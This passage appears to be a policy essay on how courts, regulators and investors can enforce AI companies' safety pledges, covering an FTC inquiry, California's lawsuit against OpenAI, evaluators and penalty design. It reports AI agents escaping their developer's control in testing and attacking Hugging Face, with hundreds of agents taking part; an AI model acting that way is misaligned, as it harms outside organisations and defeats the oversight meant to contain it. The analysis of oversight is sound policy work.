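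On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and then seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook, for example, paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating an earlier privacy order. The inquiry could therefore lead to an order that replaces a loose promise with precise terms and penalties for breaking them. Even without an order, the FTC can demand internal documents, which makes a hidden breach more likely to come out.

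### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other safety failures. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. Bonta says the company in fact broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. By OpenAI's own account, it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack.

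The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers deceptive statements, so that part of the case depends on what OpenAI told people. A judge could compare a claim of constant oversight with the company's logs, but OpenAI has more room to argue about what "robust" means. On the nuisance claim, OpenAI could be liable if its tests endangered the public, whether or not it had made any pledge.

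Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that he is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation and an order requiring monitoring systems and secure test environments. The $2,500 is far less than SB 53's $1 million, but California courts may count each misleading communication separately. In 2022 an appeal court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations.

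OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit seems to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI company has found. He said the company had published technical and independent reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on Bonta's allegations.

Bonta says that during the investigation OpenAI admitted to his office that it had recently lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. But he also accuses the company of obstruction. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports his claim that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI denies being uncooperative. If Bonta is right, even an official with subpoena power may struggle to learn what happened inside an AI company.

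Florida had already sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June, alleging among other things that they falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The case may test how specific a promise has to be to be enforceable, since "safe" could be a factual claim or a boast.

### What Anthropic's investors can do

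The state officials don't have to act, and private citizens can't enforce Illinois's law or collect SB 53's penalty. But Anthropic went public in November, and its many new shareholders can sue for themselves. They can claim damages for a materially false statement in the offering documents without proving that Anthropic meant to deceive them. For later statements, such as Amodei's essay of 30 November, they would generally have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

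US law protects many predictions by listed companies if they come with suitable warnings, though the protection doesn't cover initial offerings. Amodei's plan to start pretraining in January is a prediction of this sort. His claim that no security incident caused the delay is a statement of fact, so lying about it would be riskier.

A lawsuit could even test a promise that depends on the company's own beliefs. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. In a 2015 case involving Omnicare, a pharmacy company, the Supreme Court ruled that a statement of opinion can be false if the speaker doesn't hold it, and can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. If an investor's case got far enough, her lawyers could demand internal emails and learn what Anthropic's executives had concluded.

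But securities law protects investors, whose interests can differ from everyone else's. To win damages over a lie in the essay, investors would have to show that it cost them money, usually because the share price fell when the truth came out. If Anthropic secretly began pretraining in December and investors were pleased to learn that it was ahead of schedule, they would have no loss to claim.

### Evaluators and auditors without a law

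In September Amodei proposed that AI companies admit embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations who work inside the company. He committed Anthropic to doing this without waiting for its rivals, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could watch tests as they happen and ask engineers about an odd result the same day, whereas an annual auditor would have to rely mostly on records and memories.

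American nuclear power plants have worked under a stricter version for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at each plant. The government pays them, they have a legal right of access, and the commission publishes their reports. Anthropic and OpenAI made voluntary pledges, so their evaluators' access and freedom to publish depend on the companies' consent. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to publish may still improve the company's conduct by objecting in private, but does little for *L*, because the public hears only what the company allows. Amodei's proposed law would make evaluators compulsory.

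OpenAI had given outsiders some access before these pledges. In August METR published its own account of the Hugging Face attack and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Pusateri now cites the independent reports as evidence of openness. The public learned a good deal from them, but Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI did, so the reports don't show how much access OpenAI would allow to an incident nobody else had noticed.

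On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, along with OpenAI's president, signed an accord with Trump at the White House. It calls for each company to have "robust internal controls", an external auditor and a board committee, but it has no legal force. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. On 4 October he chose his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026).

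| Outsider | Access | Independence | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois auditor, from 2028 | Required by law | No financial interest, but the developer hires them | Summary and redacted report |
| Expert for the European Commission | The Commission can order it | The Commission appoints them | The Commission decides, within confidentiality rules |
| Embedded evaluator | By agreement with the company | From an outside organisation | By agreement with the company |
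| Auditor under the White House accord | No legal right | External to the company | No legal right |

Deception law could still give the accord some force. From 2000, American companies could receive personal data from Europe by joining Safe Harbor, a voluntary set of privacy rules, and the FTC took action against companies that falsely claimed to be members. Similarly, if a company tells customers it has an outside auditor under the accord when it has none, an official can check that the claim is false. It would be much harder to prove that a company's internal controls weren't "robust".

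### Do penalties make companies promise less?

If companies are taken to court over specific pledges but not vague ones, their lawyers may advise them to be vague. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trust a company gains is worth 10 if its pledge is specific and 4 if it is vague. The company thinks there is a 10% chance that it will break its pledge. If it does, the chance of paying a penalty is 60% for a specific pledge and 5% for a vague one.

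| Penalty | Value of a specific pledge | Value of a vague pledge | The company chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 4 − 0.25 = 3.75 | Specific |
| 200 | 10 − 12 = −2 | 4 − 1 = 3 | Vague |
| 200, plus a certain fine of 10 for vagueness | −2 | 3 − 10 = −7 | Specific |

A harsher penalty can therefore leave the public with a weaker pledge, unless the law also penalises vagueness.

In June 2024, Canada changed its competition law to require that companies be able to back up their environmental claims. The Pathways Alliance, a group of oil sands companies, promptly removed everything from its website and blamed uncertainty about the new law. Liability can silence a company this quickly, but that isn't necessarily bad, since the public was better off without the claims if they were misleading.

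The evidence from AI companies is mixed. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause soon after SB 53 took effect, which fits the theory, but it blamed its competitors rather than the law. In November, two weeks after California sued OpenAI, it publicly committed to a delay with a date attached. The gain in trust and SB 53's small penalty may help explain why it wasn't deterred from making this commitment.

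OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It has also endorsed the three states' shared approach as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. These laws let OpenAI write its own framework, which may explain why it supports them but not why it asked for compulsory monitoring. OpenAI may, however, have expected California to impose monitoring anyway after the attack.

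Compulsory monitoring is an example of minimum content, which every company's policy must include. Such requirements remove much of the reward for being vague, and because they also bind competitors, a careful company doesn't have to act alone. SB 53 could go further by requiring each framework to name the test for every threshold, the result that triggers action, and what the company must then do. It could also require companies to publish changes to their frameworks before they take effect.

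In Europe, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a code of practice that requires companies to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model hasn't yet reached. The code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it must show the European Commission in some other way that it meets the AI Act's duties.

Legislators may choose the wrong minimum requirements, or leave them in place after the technology has changed. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring a state department to recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year. New York's regulator could probably change a rule faster than a legislature could change a law. Companies might also do only what the minimum requirements demand. To discourage this, a law could set heavy penalties for breaking those requirements and lighter ones for a company that promises more than they require, falls short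 of its extra promises in good faith and reports it promptly.
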